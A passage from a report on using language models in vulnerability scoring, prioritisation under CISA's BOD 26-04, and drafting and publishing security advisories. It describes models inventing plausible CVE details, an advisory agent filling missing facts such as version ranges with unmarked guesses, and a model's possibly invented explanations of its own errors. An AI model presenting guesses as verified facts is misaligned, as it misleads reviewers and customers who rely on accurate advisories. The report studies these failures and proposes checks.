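| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

Most flaws have an attack complexity of "low", so a program that always answered "low" without reading anything could do almost as well as the models, as the last column shows. The results for privileges required, the rating that moved TarnDrop from 7.5 to 6.5, were among the weakest, and the models often confused "none" with "low".

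A final score depends on all eight ratings. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The true share is likely to be higher because mistakes probably cluster in poorly described flaws, but it cannot exceed 68%, GPT-5's accuracy on the availability rating alone.

A second model would catch few of these mistakes. All six models got availability wrong on the same 28.7% of flaws, which account for about nine tenths of GPT-5's errors on availability. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained programs to combine the six models' answers, average accuracy rose by one percentage point.

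They think the descriptions are largely to blame, since many omit the access an attacker needs or the settings that make an attack possible. Part of their evidence is weak, because they asked one of the models, GPT-4o, why it made particular mistakes, and a model's explanation of its own error may be invented. Stronger evidence is that models from five companies failed on the same records, which fits a gap in the text better than a defect in any one model. But longer descriptions did not produce better ratings, so vendors cannot fix the problem just by writing more.

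The 79% also measures agreement with the published ratings, and human scorers often disagree with one another, so some of the model's "mistakes" may be errors in the record. But the models may have seen some of the older records in training, which would make them look better at scoring new flaws than they are.

All six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3) now have successors. A newer model may well interpret an ambiguous sentence better, but it cannot tell that an attack requires an account if the text doesn't mention it. It would need the code, the full advisory or a test result. Tarn's own tool could have access to all three, so the study is a better guide to how well an outsider can score a flaw from the public record than to how well a vendor's tool can score the vendor's own product.

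### After NIST's cut in scoring

Many operators took all their scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity ratings and lists of affected products to CVE records. The database was in difficulty well before this year's growth. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite reports that its team of 21 had, by mid-2024, analysed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 records received since February. In April 2026, NIST cut back its own scoring.

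A team that relied on NIST's scores now has to check where each score comes from. Often the only remaining score will be from the organisation that issued the CVE number, which may be the vendor. A vendor such as Tarn knows its own code far better than NIST did, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a score of 7.5 to one of 9.8. When a record had scores from both NIST and the vendor, an operator could notice a disagreement and investigate.

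Records with no score are a bigger danger, because software may treat them as harmless. Suppose the hospital's patching tool displays only flaws with a score of at least 7.0. It would hide an unscored flaw along with the lower-scoring ones. Someone at the hospital should look for filters like this in every tool and report, count the unscored flaws that affect the hospital's systems, and put them in a separate list that a person reads.

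The hospital could also have a language model fill in the missing scores. That is reasonable for a first sorting, as long as the tool labels each score as a machine's estimate and keeps the text the score was based on. Without the label, a colleague who later sees "6.5" may assume it came from NIST.

### Tests on SSVC decisions

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested models on a version of the SSVC decision tree with questions about exploitation, automation, technical impact (how much control the flaw gives an attacker), and mission and wellbeing (the harm to the organisation's work and to people). The answers lead to one of four outcomes, from "track" (watch the flaw for now) to "act" (fix it immediately).

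The researchers tested four models on 384 real flaws, using twelve prompt wordings. They ran each combination three times for each of three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), making about 166,000 queries. The reference answers came from Vulnrichment, a CISA project that adds SSVC ratings to CVE records. CISA cannot know what a flaw would do to a particular organisation, so the researchers set the answers on mission and wellbeing themselves.

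The F1 score used to grade the models combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 had the best result on every question. With its most successful prompts, it scored 0.79 on exploitation, 0.66 on automation and 0.65 on technical impact, but only 0.43 on mission and wellbeing. Exploitation was probably easiest because the prompts included data about known attacks, so the model had to do little more than read it. For mission and wellbeing, the prompts described only the type of organisation. These thin descriptions partly explain the low score, but a tool at the hospital could easily have no more information than that.

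A conventional program then ran each set of answers through the decision tree. All four models produced more false positives (outcomes more urgent than the reference) than false negatives (outcomes less urgent than the reference). For three of the models, false positives also outnumbered correct outcomes. Gemini had the most correct outcomes, about 22,200 out of roughly 41,500, and about 11,900 false positives. That leaves up to 7,400 false negatives, or 18%. The researchers found that Gemini had more false negatives than any other model, which made it the most likely to delay the fix for a dangerous flaw.

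Overall agreement was poor. Al Haddad and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. In the power plant scenario, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. Gemini got over half of all outcomes right across the three scenarios but still did badly on this measure, because most flaws in the reference belong under "track" and a tool can often match them by chance.

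The four models (ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1) have been superseded, and most were cheap versions even then, because the researchers could not afford the expensive ones. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to a tool bought today. Their tendency to exaggerate deserves more attention, since outside reviewers found the same tendency in a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview.

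Overrating a single flaw is safer than underrating it, but it uses up staff time. If 100 of the hospital's 10,000 open items need emergency work and a tool wrongly flags another 200 (2%), the emergency queue grows from 100 to 300, and a team that can handle 100 will reach only a third of it. Unless the team has another way to identify the genuine emergencies, it will miss about two thirds of them.

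#### What the wider research covers

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies from 2024 to 2026. Nine dealt with assessing a known flaw and seven with prioritisation, though two of those seven are actually studies of automatic repair. Models did best when they had to choose from a few fixed labels, as in CVSS. Results on exploitation and ranking were weaker or came with more reservations.

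None of the 23 studies was a controlled comparison between a model and human analysts that measured the analysts' decisions as the outcome, so this literature offers little support for claims that a tool prioritises "better than people". One study of prioritisation found that models did better on some flaws published after their training data ended, whereas they would be expected to do worse if they were only reproducing answers from that data. This suggests that a tool's accuracy can depend on when the test flaws were published, so buyers should test on recent ones.

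The review itself is limited because a single reviewer did the screening, eight of the studies had not gone through peer review, and Ullah and colleagues did not rerun any of the experiments.

### Making a tool show its evidence

Scoring tools are easier to check if they answer one question at a time. According to Ullah and colleagues, models' scores match published scores more closely when the models rate each part of CVSS separately than when they produce a single number. Al Haddad's team had models answer the four SSVC questions and used a program to turn the answers into a decision, so anyone who doubts an outcome can find the answer that caused it.

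A team can go further and apply Splunk's requirement for proof to each answer, with the tool answering "unknown" when it has no evidence. For TarnDrop, the tool could support "no account needed" with the log of the engineer's test, and "attackers can automate this" with the script that Kobler published. If it had only the description, it would have to mark the account question as unknown, and a person would then know which fact to look for, which she couldn't tell from a score of 6.5 alone.

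This makes a rating quicker to check but doesn't guarantee that the rating is correct. A model may attach a real sentence that does not support its answer. A conventional program can confirm that the sentence occurs in the source, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the answer. None of the studies in the review tested whether a model's explanations change what analysts decide or how much they trust the model. Tidy evidence might make a reviewer less careful. Tarn could test for this by planting ratings with irrelevant evidence.

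### CISA's table of deadlines

In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to US civilian federal agencies on how quickly to fix vulnerabilities. It is the clearest official example of a prioritisation rule that people write and machines can apply. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

- **Exposure:** can the public reach the affected system?
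- **KEV status:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Automation:** can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The directive replaced a simpler system. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a vendor of vulnerability-management software, explains that the 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue, or six months if the flaw was old, regardless of where the affected system was. The 2021 directive had no category for flaws that could wait.

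Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers. The table rearranges the version in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helped develop SSVC.

| In KEV? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial impact | Not automatable, total impact | Automatable, partial impact | Automatable, total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
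| No | No | At next upgrade | At next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

"At next upgrade" means the fix can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Forensic triage means checking whether attackers have already broken in. If total impact counts as a "yes", the three-day deadline applies to all flaws with three or four yeses and to no others.

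Tenable reports that in a first analysis at one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. These results strongly support the approach, although one agency may not be typical.

People who turn such a rule into software should copy the table itself. When a flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives an attacker total control, but the system is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated, the table allows 14 days for a fix and requires no forensic triage. Tenable's summary says triage applies to every KEV flaw that gives total control, so a tool built from it would send staff to investigate machines when CISA does not require it.

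#### What the directive leaves to the agency

CISA answers the questions about KEV status, automation and technical impact, and each federal agency answers the one about exposure. CISA says it publishes its answers for every CVE number, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the coverage at 45.8% of CVE records in June. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings, so he has an interest in the gap. If his figure is roughly right, agencies have to assess automation and technical impact themselves for more than half of all flaws.

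Agencies short of time may well ask a language model these two questions, on which the best model in the SSVC study scored only 0.66 and 0.65. For an internal system with a flaw that is not in the catalogue, the answer on automation alone determines whether the agency must fix the flaw within 60 days or can wait until the next upgrade. A wrong "no" postpones the fix indefinitely, and nobody is likely to revisit the answer.

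The directive also omits SSVC's question about what harm an attack would do to the organisation's work. A server with patient scans gets the same deadline as one with canteen menus if the four answers match. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, reminds providers that the deadlines are maximums and that they should fix flaws much faster. An agency that wants to protect its most sensitive systems first has to add that rule itself and have someone decide which systems those are.

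Each agency must also write down who is responsible for what and how it will enforce its policy, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines in the table bind them from 7 December 2026.

### Two flaws and one wrong answer

The hospital is not a federal agency, but CISA encourages other organisations to adopt the same approach. In this example, the hospital uses the table, and its staff have two flaws to deal with.

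One flaw is in the program that runs the hospital's backups. It scores 9.8 because anyone who can connect to the program can take it over completely without an account. An attacker could automate the attack. The backup server is on the internal network, which the public can't reach, and the flaw is not in the KEV catalogue.

The other is the TarnDrop flaw on the internet-facing server, which has a score of 7.5. Criminals have begun to exploit the flaw, and CISA has added it to the catalogue. Kobler's script shows that an attacker can automate the attack. CERT/CC counts the disclosure of all information on a system as a total technical impact, but Tarn's engineer has established that this flaw exposes only TarnDrop's own storage area, so its impact is partial.

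| | Backup program, CVSS 9.8 | TarnDrop, CVSS 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In KEV? | No | Yes |
| Exposed? | No | Yes |
| Automatable? | Yes | Yes |
| Technical impact | Total | Partial |
| **Deadline** | **60 days** | **3 days** |
| Deadline if the answer on exposure is wrong | 3 days | 14 days |

The table puts TarnDrop 57 days ahead of the backup program because criminals are already attacking TarnDrop and can reach it. Sorting by CVSS score would mean fixing the backup program first.

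Suppose a tool reports the wrong exposure for both systems. It reports the backup server as exposed, so the staff drop other work to patch it in 3 days. That wastes effort, but an engineer who looks at the server will probably notice the mistake. The tool also reports the TarnDrop server as internal, perhaps because the inventory lists it under an internal network name. Its deadline moves from 3 days to 14, so criminals may have 11 more days to copy patient scans. The ticket looks normal throughout, and if the staff patch the server on day 13, the report will show that they met the deadline.

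Exposure is easy to get wrong. CERT/CC counts a system as exposed if untrusted people can reach it through a public network, "regardless of its physical or logical location". So a machine in the hospital's basement is exposed if a relay forwards outside connections to it. Changing the answer on exposure changes the result in six of the eight possible cases.

A scan from outside the network can test whether outsiders can reach a system. Inside Privacy reports that agencies have to continue CISA's regular scans, update their list of exposed addresses every quarter, and continuously identify and tag everything that outsiders can reach. A scan is better evidence than a language model's reading of an inventory, but it covers only listed addresses, and a quarterly list can be three months out of date.

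The two mistakes have different consequences, so the hospital can treat them differently. The tool may shorten a deadline by itself whenever it finds a sign of exposure. It may lengthen a deadline only if a recent outside scan failed to reach the machine, and a person should confirm the extension if the flaw is in the KEV catalogue.

Deadlines can also change for good reasons, such as when a system is taken off the internet. If the hospital disconnects the TarnDrop server, it has 14 days instead of three. Disconnecting it reduces the risk of new attacks but does nothing about any data criminals have already copied, so somebody should still check the logs.

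#### Keeping the evidence

A fast automatic patch can destroy evidence where the table requires forensic triage. If TarnDrop's flaw had given attackers total control, the hospital would have had to look for intruders as well as install the fix. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, allows two hours after a flaw enters the catalogue to work out whether triage applies. Within a day, staff should save evidence that disappears when a computer loses power, such as the contents of its memory, and only then install the patch. They analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

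A tool that patches and restarts every affected server as soon as CISA lists a flaw would meet the three-day deadline, but it would also erase any evidence of an intruder held in the servers' memory. The tool's authorisation should therefore require it to copy the memory first or leave those servers to a person.

### Who may defer a fix or accept the risk

Deferring fixes is normal because attackers use few of the flaws that researchers find. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or about 1.3%. Google's rate for all of this year's flaws was lower, at one in 431, or about 0.23%. Attackers may be more drawn to flaws found with AI assistance, although the two companies cover different periods and may count differently. The 1.3% is a minimum because some attacks go unnoticed and flaws found in June had only just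 become public.

A low exploitation rate per flaw adds up over a long queue. If the hospital defers 200 such flaws chosen at random, it should expect attackers somewhere to exploit two or three of them, with about a 93% chance of at least one being exploited. The hospital may not be among the victims. But a manager who approves each deferral because its risk is tiny still takes on considerable total risk, and one person should see that total.

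If the table allows a fix to wait for the next upgrade, nobody has to approve the individual case, because whoever adopted the table has already approved the delay. The hospital should check that an upgrade is scheduled. Some laboratory machines run the same software for as long as they last, so a fix left for the next upgrade would never be installed.

The laboratory's copy of TarnDrop is a harder case because the staff planned to wait and perhaps never patch it. It is on a closed network, but the attack is automatable, so the deadline in the table was 60 days at first. It is only 14 days now that the flaw is in the KEV catalogue. The plan is therefore an exception to the hospital's rule, and somebody has to take responsibility for it.

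The IT department is a poor choice to approve exceptions, because each one shortens its own queue while others would suffer the harm. The head of the laboratory can accept the risk of losing a week's work. If the machine also holds patient data, the decision should go to someone responsible for the whole hospital, such as the manager to whom the board has delegated these risks. IT staff should supply the facts and may argue for waiting.

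A useful record of the decision covers what an attacker could do on this machine, who would be harmed, what protects the machine in the meantime and when the permission ends. It should also name the facts the decision depends on. For the laboratory, the main one is that the network is closed. If a supplier later sets up a remote connection to service an instrument, the network is no longer closed, and the permission should lapse automatically.

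Software can do much of the routine work, such as calculating deadlines, watching the KEV catalogue, comparing each new scan with the recorded facts and reopening a case when a fact changes. It should not be able to extend a permission. A drafting tool can produce a convincing reason for another ninety days in seconds, and a manager with forty such requests may sign them all. The hospital can discourage this by requiring anyone who requests an extension to write down what has changed since the last one.

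## Writing, approving and timing the security advisory

Tarn has a tested fix for the flaw Ines Kobler found, which has a severity score of 7.5, and now has to tell its customers what to do. A language model can draft the advisory, but people still have to check its facts and choose when to publish.

### Errors that harm customers

Five security agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint guide for vendors in July, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They want an advisory to contain:

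- a description of the flaw and its root cause
- the affected products and versions
- information for judging the risk, such as a CVSS score
- whether attackers are using the flaw, and the signs of an attack
- the fix, and any other steps that reduce the risk
- the CVE number, and credit for the finder if she agrees

Customers should be able to read all this without logging in. The agencies also recommend publishing it in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format.

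A missing credit annoys one researcher, but some other errors expose customers to attack. The table imagines five of them in the TarnDrop advisory.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version range | The list ends at 4.5, although 4.6 has the flaw too | Customers on 4.6 do nothing |
| Workaround that fails | Switching off public links leaves older links working | Customers put off the update because they feel protected |
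| Understated severity | The score is 6.5 instead of 7.5 | The hospital's queue for flaws of 7.0 or higher omits it |
| Too much detail | The text shows which part of the link to alter | Attackers save hours of work |
| Too little detail | The text does not mention public links | Customers cannot tell whether they are exposed |

A workaround that fails can be worse than no workaround, because a customer without one at least knows its server is open to attack. Tarn can test its workaround by switching off public links on a server and running Kobler's script against it.

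How much detail to include is harder to decide. The hospital wants to know what an attack on TarnDrop looks like in its logs, but the log entry contains the altered link, which shows attackers what to do. Kobler intends to publish her demonstration on the same day, so in this case Tarn would protect nobody by leaving the log entry out.

### Plausible text about invented flaws

In 2025, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, tested what ChatGPT would write when given little more than a CVE number. They used 100 real numbers and 100 invented ones, and asked for the product, severity, weakness type, date and description of each flaw. One evaluator judged that a reader might believe 96% of the texts for real numbers and 97% of those for invented ones. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the invented numbers were real, it did not identify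 any of them as fake.

The descriptions of real flaws were also mostly made up. The evaluator rated 95 of the 100 as totally different from the original advisory and none as similar.

This result is now dated because the model is old and current tools can look up a vulnerability by its number. A vendor's drafting tool also starts from a vulnerability report, whereas ChatGPT had only the number. Newer tests that compare whole AI-written advisories with the facts are hard to find. A reviewer still cannot judge an advisory by how convincing it sounds, and needs the test results next to it.

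### Elastic's drafting agent

Besides its triage system, Elastic has an AI agent that drafts advisories. McCann describes the agent in *From vulnerability report to CVE draft in minutes*. An analyst pastes a vulnerability report into a chat window, and the agent, which runs on Claude Opus, returns a complete draft.

The core of the draft is one sentence in a standard form: a type of weakness in a certain component and version allows an attacker to cause some harm by some method. The weakness types come from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of kinds of programming mistake, and the methods come from its Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), a numbered list of attack techniques.

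In Elastic's early experiments, the model often gave CWE and CAPEC numbers that looked right but did not exist. Elastic therefore copied both catalogues into its own search engine, where a program refreshes them on a schedule. The agent has to search these copies for candidates, then retrieve the full entry for the one it selects. It may use MITRE's website only if that fails. This makes invented numbers unlikely, but the agent can still choose the wrong entry for the flaw.

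#### Rules that came from mistakes

McCann traces several of the agent's instructions to mistakes that the team had seen.

The agent had labelled flaws in Beats, Elastic's family of data collectors, as memory corruption, where an attacker can write outside the memory set aside for some data. Elastic writes Beats in Go, which normally prevents this. The agent must now identify the programming language first and avoid such labels for memory-safe languages. Elastic's published version of the instructions makes an exception for reports that clearly involve lower-level code.

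The agent can also easily choose a CAPEC entry that names the result of an attack, such as a crashed server, when the catalogue is meant for techniques. The agent must leave the entry out if no technique fits.

Other rules concern the score. The agent may not rate a data collector as attackable over the network unless the report demonstrates an attack from the internet. For products with user accounts, the rules specify which Elastic roles count as low-privilege and which as high-privilege. Fixed rules make scores more consistent across advisories. But the rule on data collectors can only lower a score, and the vendor wrote it, so someone should occasionally compare the resulting scores with scores from outside the company.

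#### The disclosure checklist and the reasoning

Before finishing, the agent uses a checklist to remove function names, file paths, parameter names, port numbers and similar details from the advisory, replacing them with general phrases such as "a user-supplied input field". This stops the advisory from becoming a set of instructions for attackers, but it can also remove a port number that customers need to block the attack at their firewall. Elastic's reviewer therefore looks for missing information as well as for details the agent failed to remove.

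The agent also writes a section for the reviewer, with its reasons for each CWE and CAPEC choice, the access an attacker needs, and one sentence for every CVSS rating. The checklist does not apply to this section, so the reviewer sees the technical details and can compare the agent's reasons with the original report. The section must therefore stay out of the published text. Keeping it in a different document from the start is safer than relying on somebody to delete it.

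#### Who checks what

| Part of the draft | Who checks it | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| CWE and CAPEC entries | Security reviewer | MITRE's catalogues and the actual flaw |
| Reasons for the CVSS ratings | Security reviewer | The vulnerability report |
| Amount of detail | Security reviewer | What customers need and what would help attackers |
| Affected configurations and workarounds | Engineers who own the product | How the affected releases behave |
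| Final score | Both teams | Their own knowledge of the flaw and the product |

The division is sensible because the engineers know which features are on by default and whether a workaround works on the affected releases. McCann reports that most drafts need only light editing.

His list of checks does not include the affected versions. Elastic may confirm these at another stage, but a team that copied the list could publish the wrong versions, which is one of the most harmful errors. At Tarn, the engineer who tested each release should approve the version range by name.

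### ESA-2026-01, an advisory with two wrong labels

McCann's example of the agent's work is ESA-2026-01, which Elastic published in January. It concerns Metricbeat, a program that collects performance data from servers. An attacker can crash it by sending malformed data.

The main paragraph of Elastic's *Metricbeat 8.19.10, 9.1.10, 9.2.4 Security Update (ESA-2026-01)* lists the weakness as "Improper Validation of Array Index (CWE-129)" and the technique as "Input Data Manipulation (CAPEC-153)". The summary at the bottom uses the same weakness name but numbers it CWE-20, and it lists the technique as "Overflow Buffers - CAPEC-100".

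Both labels in the summary are wrong. The first combines one entry's name with another's number, as MITRE's *CWE-129* shows. MITRE's *CAPEC-100* defines the second as an attack that writes outside the boundaries of a memory buffer, which may let the attacker take control of the program. The agent must not use that kind of label for software written in Go.

Elastic's next advisory, *Packetbeat 8.19.10, 9.1.10, 9.2.4 Security Update (ESA-2026-02)*, covers another of the Beats and uses the same label. A later Packetbeat advisory about the same type of weakness, *Packetbeat 8.19.11, 9.2.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-11)*, uses CAPEC-153 instead.

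It is unclear how the labels got into ESA-2026-01. The agent may have drafted the summary, somebody may have copied it from an older text, or the rule on Go may be newer than the advisory. The first item on the reviewer's list is to compare the numbers with MITRE's catalogues, but the mistake still reached the public.

The harm is probably small because the list of versions and the fix do not depend on the labels, though a customer who sees "Overflow Buffers" might wrongly fear that attackers can run programs on its servers. A conventional program could have caught both mistakes by checking that every number matches its official name and that the paragraph agrees with the summary. People are bad at this kind of comparison, and leaving it to a program would give the reviewer more time for the workaround.

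ESA-2026-01 also has no section on affected configurations or workarounds, though both are part of the agent's standard output. Its main paragraph does name the three components with the flaw. Elastic's *Metricbeat 8.19.13, 9.2.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-09)* states that the vulnerable module is off by default and that customers who cannot upgrade can disable it. The Packetbeat advisory ESA-2026-02 states, "There are no workarounds." Even that is useful, because without it customers could not tell whether anyone had looked for one.

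### "Never ask, always produce"

McCann calls one of the agent's rules "Never ask, always produce." If the report lacks information, the agent uses its own judgement to complete the draft. The analyst doesn't have to answer a list of questions before seeing a draft, and people often find it easier to correct a draft than to fill in a form.

In the published version of the rules, the agent may leave placeholders only for identifiers that might not exist yet, such as the CVE number or the final fixed version. It may use its judgement for "non-critical narrative fields", but it must decide for itself which fields are critical.

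Suppose Kobler's report mentions only version 4.6. A tool with this rule might write "all versions up to and including 4.6", a common phrase in advisories. The engineer reviewing the draft sees a normal sentence in the usual place. If the tool had asked which versions Tarn had tested, she would have noticed that nobody had tested 3.9.

Tarn can keep the advantage of a full draft by having the tool mark whether each fact came from the report, a test, the documentation or a guess. The publishing system would then block any advisory in which the version range, the workaround or the exploitation status is still a guess. This takes the engineer a few minutes longer than approving a tidy draft, but she no longer has to search the text for gaps that the tool had already found and filled with guesses.

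Like the evidence for a score, these marks can be wrong, but a program can at least check that a named test result exists.

### How databases spread an error

Few operators read every vendor's advisories. Their scanners and patching tools take data from public databases, which copy the CVE record. McCann mentions American, European and Japanese databases that import Elastic's records automatically. A wrong version number in the record can therefore reach the hospital's patching tool before anyone there has opened the advisory.

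Databases can also add errors, as they did with the Metricbeat flaw. Elastic's official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-0528* (2026), has the correct product and labels. But the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-0528* (2026) reproduces, lists the affected product as Kibana, Elastic's program for displaying data. *CVE-2026-0528* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats this error. The open-source database OSV then used the Kibana entry in an automatic conversion, and OSV's *CVE-2026-0528* (2026) assigns the flaw to the code of a third product, Elasticsearch.

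| Source | Affected product | Version 7.17.29 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's advisory | Metricbeat | Affected | 6.5 |
| CVE Program | Metricbeat | Affected | 6.5 |
| NVD, as copied by CIRCL | Kibana | Not affected | 7.5, next to Elastic's 6.5 |
| INCIBE | Kibana | Not affected | 6.5 |
| OSV's conversion | Elasticsearch | Fixed | 6.5 |

A scanner that relies on the NVD's product list could flag the hospital's Kibana server and miss Metricbeat. The hospital would have another problem if it ran version 7.17.29. Elastic lists every 7.x version as affected and offers fixes only in versions 8 and 9. But the NVD's affected range ends just before 7.17.29, so OSV's conversion recorded 7.17.29 as a fixed version, although Elastic never announced that fix.

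The scores differ because Elastic assumed the attacker was on a neighbouring network, while the NVD assumed the attacker could be anywhere. Elastic's scoring rule for data collectors may explain its choice. At least one scanner also adopted the higher score. The rating in Tenable's *Elastic Beats 7.x / 8.x &lt; 8.19.10 / 9.x &lt; 9.1.10* (2026) rose from medium to high on 10 February.

No evidence shows that an AI tool caused the Kibana mistake. The correct product was available throughout, and the NVD entry contains Elastic's own data, which names Metricbeat, alongside the wrong list. GitHub's reviewed entry, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-w2gr-585j-r428* (2026), also names the right code. Vendors can catch this kind of error with a simple program that retrieves their records from the main databases each day and reports any difference in product, versions or score.

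### Enforcing approval

Even when a team's procedures require approval for every advisory, a busy colleague may publish one without it. Publishing software can prevent this. DefectDojo's *Advisories*, documentation for one such product, describes six states: draft, in review, approved, published, revised and superseded. Nobody can publish a draft that has not gone through review. A reviewer can approve, reject with a reason, or withdraw from the review.

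An approval applies only to the exact text the reviewer read. If someone later changes the summary, impact, remedy or list of recipients, the approval lapses and the advisory goes back to review. Without this rule, an engineer could approve the version range "4.0 to 4.6", a colleague could shorten it to "4.6", and the record would show that the engineer approved a range she never saw.

Under this rule, an editor who notices a spelling mistake an hour before publication has to leave it or call the reviewers back. The reviewers may then approve the text again without rereading it, because they read it the day before. Highlighting the changed words would help. DefectDojo warns editors before they save a change that would cancel an approval.

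The software also runs five checks before publication, and blocks an advisory if a required section is empty, an approval is missing or has lapsed, no customer would receive it, a blocking comment is still open, or the embargo date has not passed. A sixth check, for the CSAF version, does not exist yet, and the software shows it as pending so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

None of these checks tests whether the advisory is true. The check for empty sections also helps little with a drafting agent that fills every section, because an invented version range passes as easily as a tested one. Tarn would need to add the check for guesses.

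The security company Snyk has people approve AI suggestions at a later point, when a flaw enters its database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages. According to Snyk's *Human + AI* (2025), AI agents look for new flaws and suggest the details, and trained analysts validate and approve them. In the years before it used AI agents, Snyk had already automated much of the work but left these questions to its analysts:

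- Is this a vulnerability or an ordinary quality problem?
- Which package and which versions does it affect?
- Is there a fix, and is there a known exploit?
- What are the right CVSS ratings, CVE number and CWE entry?

A careful analyst at this stage could stop an error like the Kibana one. But Snyk's analysts mostly deal with other people's code, so they cannot ask the engineer who wrote it, as Tarn's reviewer can. Snyk doesn't report how often its analysts reject a suggestion, which makes it hard to judge how much their approval adds.

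### Choosing when to publish

An advisory can be accurate and approved days before it should be published. Once Tarn releases the fix, attackers can study it, so the publication date also determines how much time customers have to react.

On 18 May 2026, the makers of Drupal, a program for running websites, announced that an urgent security update would arrive two days later between 17:00 and 21:00 UTC. They warned that attackers might need only hours or days to exploit the flaw. The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance* reports that researchers at Miggo Security, using Claude, had a working exploit 51 minutes after they detected the public patch. The model cost them less than $10. Early on 22 May, Drupal's security team updated its advisory to say that attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaw.

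Itai Goldman, Miggo's technology chief, wrote in SC Media that a researcher had to step in once when the model got stuck. He estimated that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. This is one case, reported by a company that sells security products, and nobody timed an unaided expert for comparison. The 51-minute result is also old enough that a newer model might be faster.

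The case means that Tarn should complete all approvals before it releases the fix. If it released TarnDrop 4.7 at nine and approved the advisory at eleven, attackers could have a working exploit before customers knew why the update mattered. The workaround also becomes more important. Goldman points out that most organisations cannot safely change a live system within 51 minutes, and he recommends blocking the attack with a temporary measure before installing the tested fix. Customers can do that only if the advisory includes a temporary measure that works.

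Announcing the date beforehand helps both defenders and attackers. One web agency with 21 client sites to secure was able to review and test the patches as they arrived. Goldman's team also used the two days to prepare. Advance notice seems worthwhile for a product with many customers who need staff on hand, as long as the announcement does not reveal where the flaw is.

#### The argument over shorter embargoes

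On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. In his message, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he described a flood of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

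He also wrote that companies that run public language models use people's prompts as training data, so details of a secret flaw might later appear in answers to other users. He concluded that nobody should use a language model to write a patch or an advisory while the flaw is under embargo.

That rule would forbid Elastic's analysts from pasting reports into the agent before the fix is out, as they do now. The risk of the leak that Stanley fears depends on the contract and on where the model runs. Many business services do not train on customers' data, and a model on the vendor's own machines sends nothing outside. Stanley assumed some delay before training data could reach other users and asked how long it was. Tarn can address most of this concern by naming the services that staff may use for embargoed reports and blocking the rest.

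His point about rediscovery is stronger, because two people who run similar tools on the same code may well find the same flaw. But this is a better argument for a shorter embargo than for no embargo. If Tarn published Kobler's flaw on the day she reported it, every attacker would know about it before any customer had a fix. With an eight-week embargo, somebody else might find it during that time, but that isn't certain.

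The five agencies take a middle position. They say a vendor's policy can set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, and that the vendor and researcher should adjust it together, for example to allow for testing. CISA and its partners also warn that a long embargo may not reduce the risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently, and that a leak becomes more likely as more parties take part.

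#### Who may shorten an embargo

An embargo is an agreement, so the head of product security should normally agree on a new publication date with Kobler. If other vendors have the same flaw, she also has to consult them or their coordinator, because publishing early would expose their customers. When attacks are under way, she may not be able to wait for everyone's consent, so she needs the authority to publish after trying to reach them. A deputy should have the same authority at night.

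The evidence determines how far she should move the date.

| Evidence | Who confirms it | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's logs show the attack | An engineer who reads the logs | Publishing within hours, with only the workaround if the fix isn't ready |
| The details are already public | An engineer who compares them with the flaw | Publishing at once |
| A second researcher reports the same flaw | An engineer who compares the causes | Publishing as soon as the fix passes its tests |
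| An AI tool found the flaw | The finder | A shorter period from the start |
| A monitoring tool flags online talk about TarnDrop | Nobody yet | An analyst's attention, but no new date |

An early TarnDrop advisory would help customers because they can switch off public links before version 4.7 is available. Without this workaround, publishing before the fix would mainly help attackers, and the head of product security should wait for stronger evidence.

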